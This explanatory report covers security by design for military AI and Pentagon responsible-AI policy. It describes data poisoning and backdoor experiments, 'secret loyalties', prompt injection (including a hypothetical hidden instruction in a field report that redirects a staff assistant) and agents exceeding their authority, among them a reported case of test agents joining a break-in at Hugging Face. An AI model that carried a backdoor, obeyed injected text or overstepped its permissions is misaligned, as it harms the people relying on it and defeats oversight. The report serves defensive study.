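# Security by design for AI systems and defence department responsible-AI frameworks

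## What do "secure by design" and "responsible AI" mean in a defence department?

Security by design means building protection against attack and misuse into a system from the first design decision, and maintaining it for as long as the system runs, instead of adding it after release. The idea comes from ordinary software engineering, and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence. Defence departments also want their AI to be lawful, reliable and under human control, which the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) calls "responsible AI". Cybersecurity agencies developed security by design and defence officials developed responsible AI, but a military AI project has to satisfy both, and operators cannot use a system responsibly for long if an enemy can fool it.

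### Secure by design

The usual reference for "secure by design" is CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a guide for software makers. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the civilian body within the US Department of Homeland Security that helps companies and public agencies defend their networks. It first published the guide in April 2023 with American and foreign partners. A longer edition that October carried the names of eighteen organisations, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cybersecurity.

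The agencies call a product secure by design if its maker built it in a way that "reasonably protects" against intruders reaching devices, data and connected infrastructure. The word "reasonably" is a concession, since they expect such products to still have vulnerabilities. They argue that a large share of vulnerabilities come from a few root causes, so a maker who removes a cause removes a whole class of flaws. They describe a manufacturer that repairs one spot where a program fails to check user input, after which attackers find another path through the code that lacks the same check. Fixing such spots one at a time can go on for years. The alternative is to unify the code so that every input passes the check, or to write the program in a language that rules out common memory errors, and customers may never notice either change.

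Before anyone writes code, the maker draws up a threat model, an account of who might attack this particular product and how, and includes protections against those attacks in the design. The agencies also want several layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the next.

Three principles support the method:

- **The maker owns the security outcomes of its customers.** What counts is whether customers suffer break-ins, however much the maker spent on preventing them. The agencies are especially hard on the "hardening guide", a manual that leaves customers to switch on protections the maker left off. They want products to be "secure by default", with the important protections already on and at no extra charge, as seat belts come with a car.
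- **The maker is transparent and accountable.** It publishes complete and accurate records of the flaws in its products. A long list can look bad, but the agencies warn against reading it that way, because makers who test thoroughly find more.
- **Leadership comes from the top.** Security competes with new features and early release dates, and only senior executives can settle that competition in its favour. The agencies admit that development may cost more, and expect lower maintenance and patching costs in the long run.

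CISA and its partners wrote that all three principles apply to AI systems and models, though some of the practices for carrying them out may need changing. They had no power to make anyone follow the principles. CyberScoop, a trade news outlet, reported that some people praised the campaign for bringing industry together around shared principles, while others saw it as a "pinky promise" in place of regulation.

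### Responsible AI

The Pentagon's definition is broader and looser. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes responsible AI as the department's "dynamic approach to the design, development, deployment, and use of AI systems", which applies its ethical principles to make those systems more trustworthy. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress and can recommend changes but cannot order them. Under the ethical principles, which date from February 2020, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

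The word "use" is important in that definition. A manufacturer can do most of what secure by design requires before releasing a product, but nobody can finish the work of responsible AI by then, because it also depends on what a commander later does with the system, where, and under whose authority.

The definition also has a practical purpose that is easy to miss behind the word "ethical", which is to speed adoption. Pentagon officials argued in their 2022 plan for responsible AI that people hesitate to use systems they do not trust, so work on trustworthiness leads to faster adoption. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which issues the department's guidance on the subject, makes the same case on its web page *Responsible AI*. It describes a responsible approach as one that innovates faster than threats emerge and is effective enough to justify confidence in the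 technology. The page also states that the department does not develop or deploy AI that is inconsistent with the principles, but this is a statement of policy, and evidence from actual projects is needed to show how far practice matches it.

The Pentagon can also change what "responsible AI" covers. GAO reports that the January 2026 AI strategy tied responsible AI to models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The five principles contain no such condition on suppliers' terms.

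### Security, safety and responsibility

Security, safety and responsibility are distinct, though people in this field often use the words interchangeably. Security is a system's ability to resist an adversary who wants it to fail or leak information. Safety means avoiding accidental harm. Responsibility means that people use the system lawfully, and that an identifiable person makes the decision and can answer for it afterwards.

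Official documents do not keep to these meanings. In a footnote to their guide, CISA and its partners acknowledge that "safety" has several senses, then use it to mean protecting customers from malicious cyber activity, which is usually called security. The Pentagon's terms also differ from those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's body for measurement and technical standards. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, compares the Pentagon's principles with NIST's draft terms. It matches the Pentagon's "governable" to NIST's "safe" and "equitable" to "managing bias", but advises keeping the Pentagon's "responsible" and "traceable" because both belong to the military setting. CSET worried that engineers, buyers and operators who attach different meanings to one word will misunderstand one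 another in the middle of a project.

The two hypothetical image classifiers below, programs that label what appears in a picture, illustrate the differences. The Pentagon has used such software since 2017, when it set up Maven, a project that automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to anything that looks unusual.

An AI system can be secure and still be used irresponsibly. Suppose an army has protected a vehicle classifier well. Its engineers know where every training image came from, have locked down the finished model so that outsiders cannot alter it, and have tested it against camouflage designed to deceive it. A headquarters then uses the classifier to pick targets in a crowded city, although the engineers trained it on military columns in open desert. No enemy has tampered with the software, but no officer has the job of checking its labels,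 and nobody records who approved a strike.

Suppose a navy uses a ship classifier with great care. Lawyers have reviewed the intended use, trained analysts compare each label with other intelligence, and a named officer signs every decision. But the developers never considered that an opponent might study the model. A smuggler paints a certain pattern on a deck, and the classifier labels the vessel a fishing boat. The analysts follow every procedure and let it pass, because the label gives them no reason to look again. The navy is using its classifier responsibly, even though almost anyone could fool it with paint.

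Either program could also be unsafe without any enemy or misconduct. If the developers collected all their pictures in clear weather, fog alone might make the ship classifier miss a ferry.

The remedies also differ. Better encryption would not help the people in that city, and another legal review would not expose the painted deck. But the two problems overlap. The navy's officer is formally accountable for a judgement that the smuggler has in effect made, so any serious account of responsible use has to include security. The Pentagon's principle of reliability already covers security alongside safety and effectiveness. Responsible use can also improve security, since an analyst with the authority and the habit of questioning a label may catch an attack that the engineers missed.

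### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House put the two ideas under one heading in *America's AI Action Plan*, a set of policy recommendations for the whole federal government. The item, "Promote Secure-By-Design AI Technologies and Applications", is short. The text archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by warning that certain hostile inputs can degrade AI systems. Its examples are data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training data so that a model learns what the attacker wants, and attacks on privacy. According to the plan, the government therefore has a duty to protect the systems it relies on, above all in national security, from "spurious or malicious inputs".

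The first recommendation is that the Pentagon, working with NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), "continue to refine" its frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits for responsible AI and for generative AI, which produces text or images. The second is that ODNI, in consultation with the Pentagon and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies. Assurance here means gathering evidence that a system does what its users need and withstands interference.

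The pairing is slightly odd because the stated reason is entirely about attack, with nothing in the passage on lawful use or accountability, while the remedy is more work on documents that the Pentagon wrote to carry out a set of ethical principles. One plausible reading is that the White House valued those documents mainly for their help with testing and security. They might not have survived, since President Trump had cancelled many of the previous administration's AI directives within weeks of taking office. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* took the passage as a sign that responsible AI had apparently won White House approval. The same article noted that the plan is not an executive order, so it recommends that the Pentagon continue this work but does not require it.

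### Who does what in the Pentagon

CDAO would lead most of that work, and its place in the hierarchy has changed more than once. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces the history. In 2018 the Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its chief information officer. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of CDAO to succeed the centre and report directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved it one level lower, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the department's adoption of AI. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion" and cited the view of Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the centre's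 first director, that the forces would conclude AI was no longer a priority. Supporters replied that the new arrangement would connect research more closely to use in the field.

Rank matters because CDAO depends on others to carry out its guidance. According to GAO, the office writes policy and provides tools and training, while the military services and defence agencies do the work with their own staff and money.

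Since September 2025 the Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War, a secondary title that President Trump gave it by executive order. *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 and said that existing programmes would continue. The new name follows a presidential order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, explained that the order changes no existing AI regulation and marks no technical milestone. She also found that the office's redesigned website now names only its head and the principal deputy, so outsiders can no longer learn there who is in charge of responsible AI. The responsible-AI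 guidance predates the change and carries the name CDAO.

Much of what happens to an individual system depends on two procedures. Test and evaluation systematically measures whether a system works, is safe and resists attack, before and after the forces begin to use it. An authority to operate is a designated official's formal decision to accept a system's security risk and let it run on a government network.

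Secure by design and responsible AI are both harder to achieve when a system is built on a foundation model bought from a company. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model trained on broad data, which customers adapt to many tasks. CISA's first principle makes the company responsible for the security of what it sells, while the Pentagon's ethical principles make the department's staff responsible for how they use it. A buyer who has not seen the training data can do little about a flaw that came from it, except test for the flaw and write protections into the contract. In a separate review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO named testing requirements and data rights as contract terms worth learning from. Officials at the Pentagon and three other agencies told GAO that their policies did not require them to collect such lessons.

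## Why is an AI system harder to secure than ordinary software?

Programmers write the behaviour of ordinary software line by line, so when it fails, somebody can usually find the faulty line and change it. A modern AI model gets its behaviour from training. Developers choose a design and a body of data, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the data well enough. The code that runs the finished model may contain no mistakes. Everything the model has learned, including anything an enemy arranged for it to learn, is stored in the weights, and an engineer who opens the file sees only numbers.

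CISA advises software makers to eliminate whole classes of flaws by removing their root cause, which is hard to do when a system's behaviour is learned. A developer who finds that a classifier mislabels a picture can train it further on that picture with the right label, but the classifier may still mislabel similar pictures. In a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) contrasts the field with cryptography, where mathematicians can prove that some methods are secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and researchers have begun to prove limits on how well the common defences can work. Engineers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work in practice, and a new kind of attack may defeat them.

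Language models add another difficulty because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's question and any attached document as one sequence of text, and repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by typing a passage, or hiding it in material the model will read, that makes the model follow their instructions instead of its operator's.

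In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explained why security staff tend to underestimate prompt injection. They think of SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which an intruder types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Web developers eventually solved that problem by specifying in advance which part of a request is a command, so that the database engine can never treat a visitor's input as one. A language model does not inherently separate instructions from data. Developers can mark a passage as data, or train the model to give their own instructions priority, but neither method guarantees that separation. Blocking suspicious phrases also achieves little, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request. David C therefore thinks developers will probably never solve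 prompt injection the way they solved SQL injection.

An AI system has servers, passwords and network connections like any other computer system, and the old attacks on those still work. The attacks below are additional.

### The main attacks

Security specialists classify attacks by the property each one breaks. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system or its data, and availability means that the system works when people need it.

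| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it mainly breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Control over something the system will observe | Integrity |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | A way to add or change some training data | Integrity, sometimes availability |
| Prompt injection | A way to get text in front of the model | Any of the three |
| Extraction of data or of the model | The ability to send queries | Confidentiality |
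| Theft of weights | Access to the machines or people that hold them | Confidentiality |
| Compromised supplier | A place in the chain of models, data and software | Integrity, and through it the others |

Altered inputs are the oldest of these concerns. An attacker changes an object or image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier mislabels it. NIST cites cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Knowing the model's internals helps, but an attacker who can only submit images and observe the outputs can also succeed. In war, the need for access to the model's inputs hardly limits attackers, because each side decides how its own vehicles, ships and buildings look to the other side's sensors.

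A person with permission to query a model may be able to reconstruct pieces of its training data, establish whether a particular record was in that data, or gather enough answers to build a working imitation of the model. Even confirming that a record was in the data can expose a defence department's activities. If an adversary can establish that a ship classifier was trained on photographs of a certain harbour, it has learned that somebody was photographing the harbour. Queries can also reduce a model's availability. Researchers have found inputs that make a model consume far more time and energy than usual.

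Stealing a model's weights requires a break-in or an insider, but it gives the thief the model itself rather than the approximation that extraction yields. The thief can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, and can test altered inputs on the copy before trying one on the original. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original keeps working.

AI systems also depend heavily on suppliers, because few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most download or rent one, adapt it with data that may come from contractors, and run it with software packages that other people maintain. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists model repositories, training infrastructure and software dependencies as places where an attacker can get in before the customer has done anything. It adds that securing an individual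 model cannot address such threats. Cisco sells security products and gains from a long list of dangers, but the point follows from how companies build these systems. An organisation with a well-defended network can still bring in a tampered model through an authorised purchase.

### How many documents does it take to poison a model?

Researchers used to measure data poisoning as a share of the training data, for instance 0.1 percent. Developers train larger models on more data, so even that share of a large model's data is more text than an attacker could plausibly plant. On this reasoning, a model's size gave it some protection against poisoning.

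In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. They were trying to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until a prompt contained the phrase, and would then produce nonsense.

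The team measured the attack's effect by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant the writing was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The attack worked almost equally well on the largest and smallest models, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

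Gibberish is a mild form of harm, and 13 billion parameters is small beside the leading commercial models. Anthropic, in its own summary of the work, wrote that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Earlier research had found those behaviours harder to plant. Two smaller experiments in the same study narrow the gap a little:

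- The team took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and again the number of poisoned examples decided the outcome.
- They then attacked fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The absolute count mattered most here too, and the model went on refusing when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary safety test would have given it good marks.

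Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poisoned data. They had only three cases to compare, so they did not draw a general rule. A buyer who retrains a purchased model may therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing whether any of it remains.

Anthropic argues that the study mostly does not favour attackers, because they struggle less with the number of documents than with getting chosen documents into a company's data set at all, and because defenders can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to a plan. This is fair, but 250 documents among 260 billion tokens are hard to find by inspection, and the access problem can be overcome. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public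 code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit that text to get past the model's safety guardrails. However, Banerjee and Aarne go too far when they read the 250-document result as a sign that a few samples can poison a model of any size, since that study included no model above 13 billion parameters.

For a defence department, the fine-tuning result may matter more than the main result. A department cannot monitor the whole public web, but it does fine-tune models on its own records, some of which outside contractors collect or label. Adding clean records will not reliably prevent a few hundred poisoned ones from affecting the model. Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate such contractors, and that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than the poisoning of web pages.

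### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A gibberish backdoor could disable a model at a bad moment, but Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned with subversion, which makes a working model advance the attacker's interests to varying degrees. They distinguish this from sabotage, which makes a model less capable and is fairly easy to catch because a weakened model does badly on tests of ability.

The crudest form of tampering gives a model a general political slant, which standard evaluations should reveal. A more sophisticated form is a backdoor activated by a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an autonomous weapon that avoids engaging any target displaying a certain marking, and a coding assistant that writes subtly insecure code only when it detects signs that it is working on American software, whether for a bank, a technology company or a government agency. The most sophisticated form is what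 they call a secret loyalty, which needs no trigger because the model works towards the attacker's goals across many situations and conceals that it is doing so.

Testing is weak against triggers because testers try a finite number of inputs, and the attacker may have chosen any word, image or combination of circumstances as the trigger. An attacker can also require two conditions at once, one of which never occurs in the developer's laboratory. Ordinary security tools can compare a program with its approved version and flag an altered line, but poisoned data changes what the model learns, so the developer's official copy contains the backdoor and there may be no clean version to compare it with.

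Secret loyalties would be worse than backdoors, since testers would have no trigger to search for and the model might behave well whenever it detected a test. But the warning about them is a forecast, without the experimental support that exists for backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for somebody else, but thought that models might acquire these in the near future. A department that buys systems for ten or twenty years of service still has reason to take the forecast seriously, because it will probably replace the model inside those systems several times.

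### How often does prompt injection succeed?

An attacker using prompt injection only needs to get text into a finished model's input and doesn't have to tamper with its training data. Developers have become much better at resisting these attacks, and some now publish figures on how well their models resist them.

In late 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested how well Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with a hundred. Competing models did worse, with rates as high as 92 percent.

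If each attempt independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 38 percent of the time with ten attempts and about 99 percent with a hundred. The measured rate for a hundred attempts was well below that, at 63 percent, which suggests that the model resisted attack in some situations however often the attacker tried and was weak in others. The average does not show which situations are weak, which is what a defender most wants to know.

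A model's resistance to prompt injection depends even more on the setting, so any claim of resistance should specify the task the model is doing. VentureBeat reported the figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

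By the summer of 2026, attack success rates were far lower. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browsing agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, it reported, 2.0 percent of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for the preceding model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in September that its newer Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which the attack is placed inside documents and web pages. The late-2025 figures came from an older test and are not directly comparable with these, but the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures are comparable with each other.

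Prompt injection may be close to solved for casual use, but an intelligence service can make many attempts, choose the weakest setting and wait. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, yet even if those scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, it would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent. Real attackers deliberately look for whatever the testers left out. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, which matches the NCSC's view, and nothing in the newer figures contradicts it. Success rates have fallen because developers trained better models, but those models still receive instructions and data in the same stream.

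### A staff assistant reads a hidden instruction

How much a successful injection matters depends on what the model can do. In a hypothetical headquarters, a language model summarises overnight reports from the headquarters' own units, allied liaison officers and local contacts. One report from a local contact contains an instruction to leave out any mention of activity near a certain bridge, written in white text on a white background. The officer who opens the file sees an ordinary page about road conditions, but the model receives the hidden instruction along with everything else.

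David C gives a civilian version, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the application. In both cases the attacker never logs in, and someone else brings the attack into the system in the normal course of work.

Suppose first that the assistant can only write a summary. The summary omits the bridge, and the commander may send a convoy over it. This is a serious breach of integrity even though the model only produces text, because officers rely on the summary when they have no time to read all the originals. But the attacker cannot act in an officer's place and can do damage only by influencing what the officer believes. An analyst who reads the other reports about the bridge may notice the omission. The original documents also remain in the file, so investigators can later work out what happened.

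If the headquarters lets the assistant send messages, the same kind of hidden passage can make it forward the night's other reports to an outside address. This breaches confidentiality within seconds, and nobody can undo it. The passage can also make the assistant send a false update to subordinate units, which will probably believe it because it comes from the headquarters' own account.

Finally, suppose the assistant can task other systems, for example by requesting drone flights. A hidden instruction could move a drone away from the bridge, or attack availability by filing so many requests that the real ones are delayed. If one of those other systems is itself a language model, the assistant's message may pass the attacker's instructions to it. The second model then has even less basis for treating them as suspect, because they come from a system on its own side of the boundary.

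The attacker's small effort and the model's weakness are the same in each version, and only the permissions differ. David C recommends assuming, as a worst case, that outsiders whose text a model reads have direct access to any tool connected to it. By that standard, the headquarters in the last version has let a local contact command its drones. Permissions also affect which of the success rates above are tolerable. A 2 percent chance of a misleading summary might be tolerable in an office that checks its summaries, but the same chance of leaking the night's reports probably is not. Designers therefore try to limit what a deceived model can do as well as how often attackers deceive it.

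Monitoring is difficult in such a case because each action looks legitimate. The assistant used its own account and permissions to send the kind of message it sends every day. A log would record who sent the message and when, but unless it also includes the full text the model received, investigators may never connect the leak to a report about road conditions.

### Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

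The threats described so far all involve an adversary, but an agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools, can also do unauthorised things without one. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's finances and makes a payment by mistake. Because such errors raise the question of who is responsible, Arora and Hastings propose adding accountability to the security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

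Engineers know how to think about accidents, such as a mistaken payment, but the events of July 2026 were different. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by the evaluation group METR with a colleague from Redwood Research, found that hundreds of agents in an OpenAI test joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did so even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that this was outside their assigned tasks.

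A threat model built around outsiders assumes that an attacker must cross a boundary to get in, but an AI agent starts inside, with credentials that its operators gave it on purpose. When the threat is the agent itself, filters on incoming text will not catch anything, because no malicious text came in. An audit of suppliers may find nothing wrong either, because the agent's aim may come from the job itself, for instance when its operators want a high score on a task that happens to be impossible.

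The existing security category closest to a misaligned AI agent is the insider threat, an employee who misuses legitimate access. Banerjee and Aarne list such agents alongside insiders, hostile states and terrorist groups as possible sources of attack. Security officers vet employees by checking their debts, foreign contacts and past conduct, and they rely on most people's fear of prison. Neither safeguard carries over to AI agents. A disloyal employee is also usually one person, whereas an organisation may run a thousand copies of the same agent, and a tendency in one copy is likely to exist in all of them.

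People responsible for protecting AI systems have started to treat the systems themselves as a possible threat. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty experts from industry, government and research which kinds of work should be funded first. Threat modelling for AI systems that attack the infrastructure hosting them ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the people behind the study work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the study's recommendations could benefit the company. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about exactly where the money should go, but it does show that specialists are considering this threat.

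## What does building security into an AI system involve?

Much of the official advice on securing AI builds on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which NCSC and CISA issued in November 2023 with 21 partner agencies. The partners included the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, and the cybersecurity authorities of Chile and Singapore. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the defence contractor Palantir contributed to the text.

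The agencies wrote mainly for providers, meaning any organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An army that fine-tunes a purchased model and fields the result is therefore a provider as well as a customer. Under secure by design, makers are responsible for their customers' security, and the agencies extend this responsibility to cover everyone further down the supply chain. A provider that cannot remove a risk should at least tell its customers what risk they are accepting and how to use the component securely.

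### The four stages of the 2023 guidelines

At the design stage, the team first asks whether the task needs AI at all. It then draws up a threat model, which covers the harm to users and society if an attacker takes over the AI component or the component behaves unexpectedly. The agencies treat the choice between training a new model, adapting an existing one and renting one over the internet as a security decision, because each option brings different suppliers into the system. They also advise handling a downloaded model as untrusted code, since some model files can run commands on the computer that loads them. The team scans the file and opens it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm.

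Other design decisions defend against particular attacks. Restricting what the model can do to files and outside systems limits the damage from prompt injection. Leaving unnecessary detail out of the answers makes extraction harder, so a ship classifier that returns only a label reveals less than one that adds an exact confidence score. Checking user feedback before the model learns from it closes one route for data poisoning. The agencies offer less against altered inputs, such as the smuggler's painted deck. They ask the team to consider adversarial training, in which developers show the model deceptive examples with the right labels, but this helps mainly against the kinds of deception the developers anticipated.

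During development, the team holds its suppliers to the standards it applies to other software, and for mission-critical systems it keeps an alternative ready in case a supplier fails to meet them. It records where the training data came from, what the model is for and how it is likely to fail. It also keeps earlier versions of its models, data and prompts so it can restore a known good copy after an attack. These records help investigators trace poisoned data once somebody suspects it, but they are not a way to detect it.

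For deployment, the agencies want the team to compute a cryptographic hash of the model file as soon as training ends. This short fingerprint changes if the file does, so anyone who loads the model later can check that nobody has altered it. The agencies also want the team to control who can query the model and watch for query patterns that suggest extraction. The team should release the system only after security tests, including red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an enemy would. The agencies consider incidents inevitable, so they expect the team to prepare a response plan and offline backups in advance.

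Once the system is in use, the team monitors its behaviour for changes. A sudden change may mean an intrusion, while a gradual one may only mean that real-world conditions now differ from the training data. The team also logs the model's inputs, including prompts, which investigators at the hypothetical headquarters would need to trace the leak. Since changing the data, the model or even a prompt can alter the system's behaviour, the agencies recommend testing a major update as a new version.

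### What governments and standards bodies have added

The 2023 guidelines cover all of this in eight pages, and most later documents develop one part of it. Two of these, both advisory, come from the NSA and its partners. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) is for organisations that run a model somebody else built. *AI Data Security* (May 2025) covers, among other things, data sets that consist of links to web pages rather than the pages themselves. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new text there, and everyone who downloads the data set afterwards will train on it. If the curator publishes a hash of each item, later users can discard whatever has changed, but the hash cannot show that an item was harmless when the curator first collected it.

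The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued a similar technical specification that April. UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, reported that the specification has 13 core principles and 72 "trackable" ones, which makes it closer to a checklist than the 2023 guidelines. ETSI (2026) announced a full European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard builds on both the 2023 guidelines and the code, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* by techUK, the British technology trade association.

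ETSI's standard is final and in force, but an organisation has to follow it only if a law or contract requires it. It adds a fifth phase, the end of a system's life, which the 2023 guidelines mention only briefly. A retired computer may still hold a model's weights and training data, so careless disposal can give an enemy material that access controls had protected for years.

NIST is adapting two of its tools to AI and has finished neither. One is the Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, sets AI-specific priorities for those outcomes in three areas: protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cyber defence ("Defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart") (NIST, 2025). The draft appeared in December 2025 and drew more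 than 1,400 comments (NIST, *Discussion Essay*, 2026). NIST was still reviewing them in mid-November 2026 (NIST, *Cyber SI Profile* web page).

The other tool is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from which federal agencies choose protections for their systems. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a rule about who may change a file, and an overlay adapts a set of controls to one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. These overlays could matter more than another set of principles, because assessors already know how to check whether a control is in place. They would also add to ordinary protections, since NIST (2026) assumes in its outline for predictive AI that an organisation already has the controls for a moderate-impact system in place.

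But the overlays are late. NIST first aimed for a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that the overlay for predictive AI would arrive that summer. At the start of December, the newest document on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was still the outline from January. The page's latest entry, from October, records a change of name.

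Guidance on agents has developed faster. In May 2026 cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States (including the NSA), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It is the most detailed of the joint documents on how to limit what an agent can do. In its introduction, it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also acknowledges there that agents increasingly operate in defence and support mission-critical work, so some organisations have already gone beyond that advice.

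In November NIST followed with a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them, which is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). A month earlier, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) set out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved. The three agencies tell AI developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them.

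### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Many of these measures try to keep the model from being deceived or stolen. Security by design has a stricter meaning when applied to a system's architecture, which is how its parts are arranged and what each part can do to the others. A suitable architecture prevents certain harms even when the model obeys an attacker.

The basic rule is least privilege, which means that each part of a system has only the access its task requires. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an organisation ignores this rule and gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to save staff trouble. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. No alarm goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent using its own permissions. The agencies recommend making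 credentials expire when a job ends and checking permissions at every request. A system that checks only at start-up may keep accepting a permission that no longer makes sense.

Isolation keeps one failure from spreading. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions cover both tasks, so it does both and destroys evidence. The agencies would put agents in enclaves without write access to logs, and would hold every request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

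Human approval is for actions that would do serious damage or be hard to reverse. The agencies insist that the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent that could decide for itself could also decide not to ask. But approval depends on the approver's attention, and an officer who receives two hundred requests in a shift will probably start to approve them without reading them carefully. Approval can also fail if the request contains only the agent's own description of the action, because an attacker who has deceived the agent may have written that description.

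Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state that worked. It can restore an altered file or an agent's former configuration, but it cannot recall a leaked report or a launched weapon. Logging also has limits, because an agent's long chains of reasoning produce so much repetitive text that the important line is hard to find.

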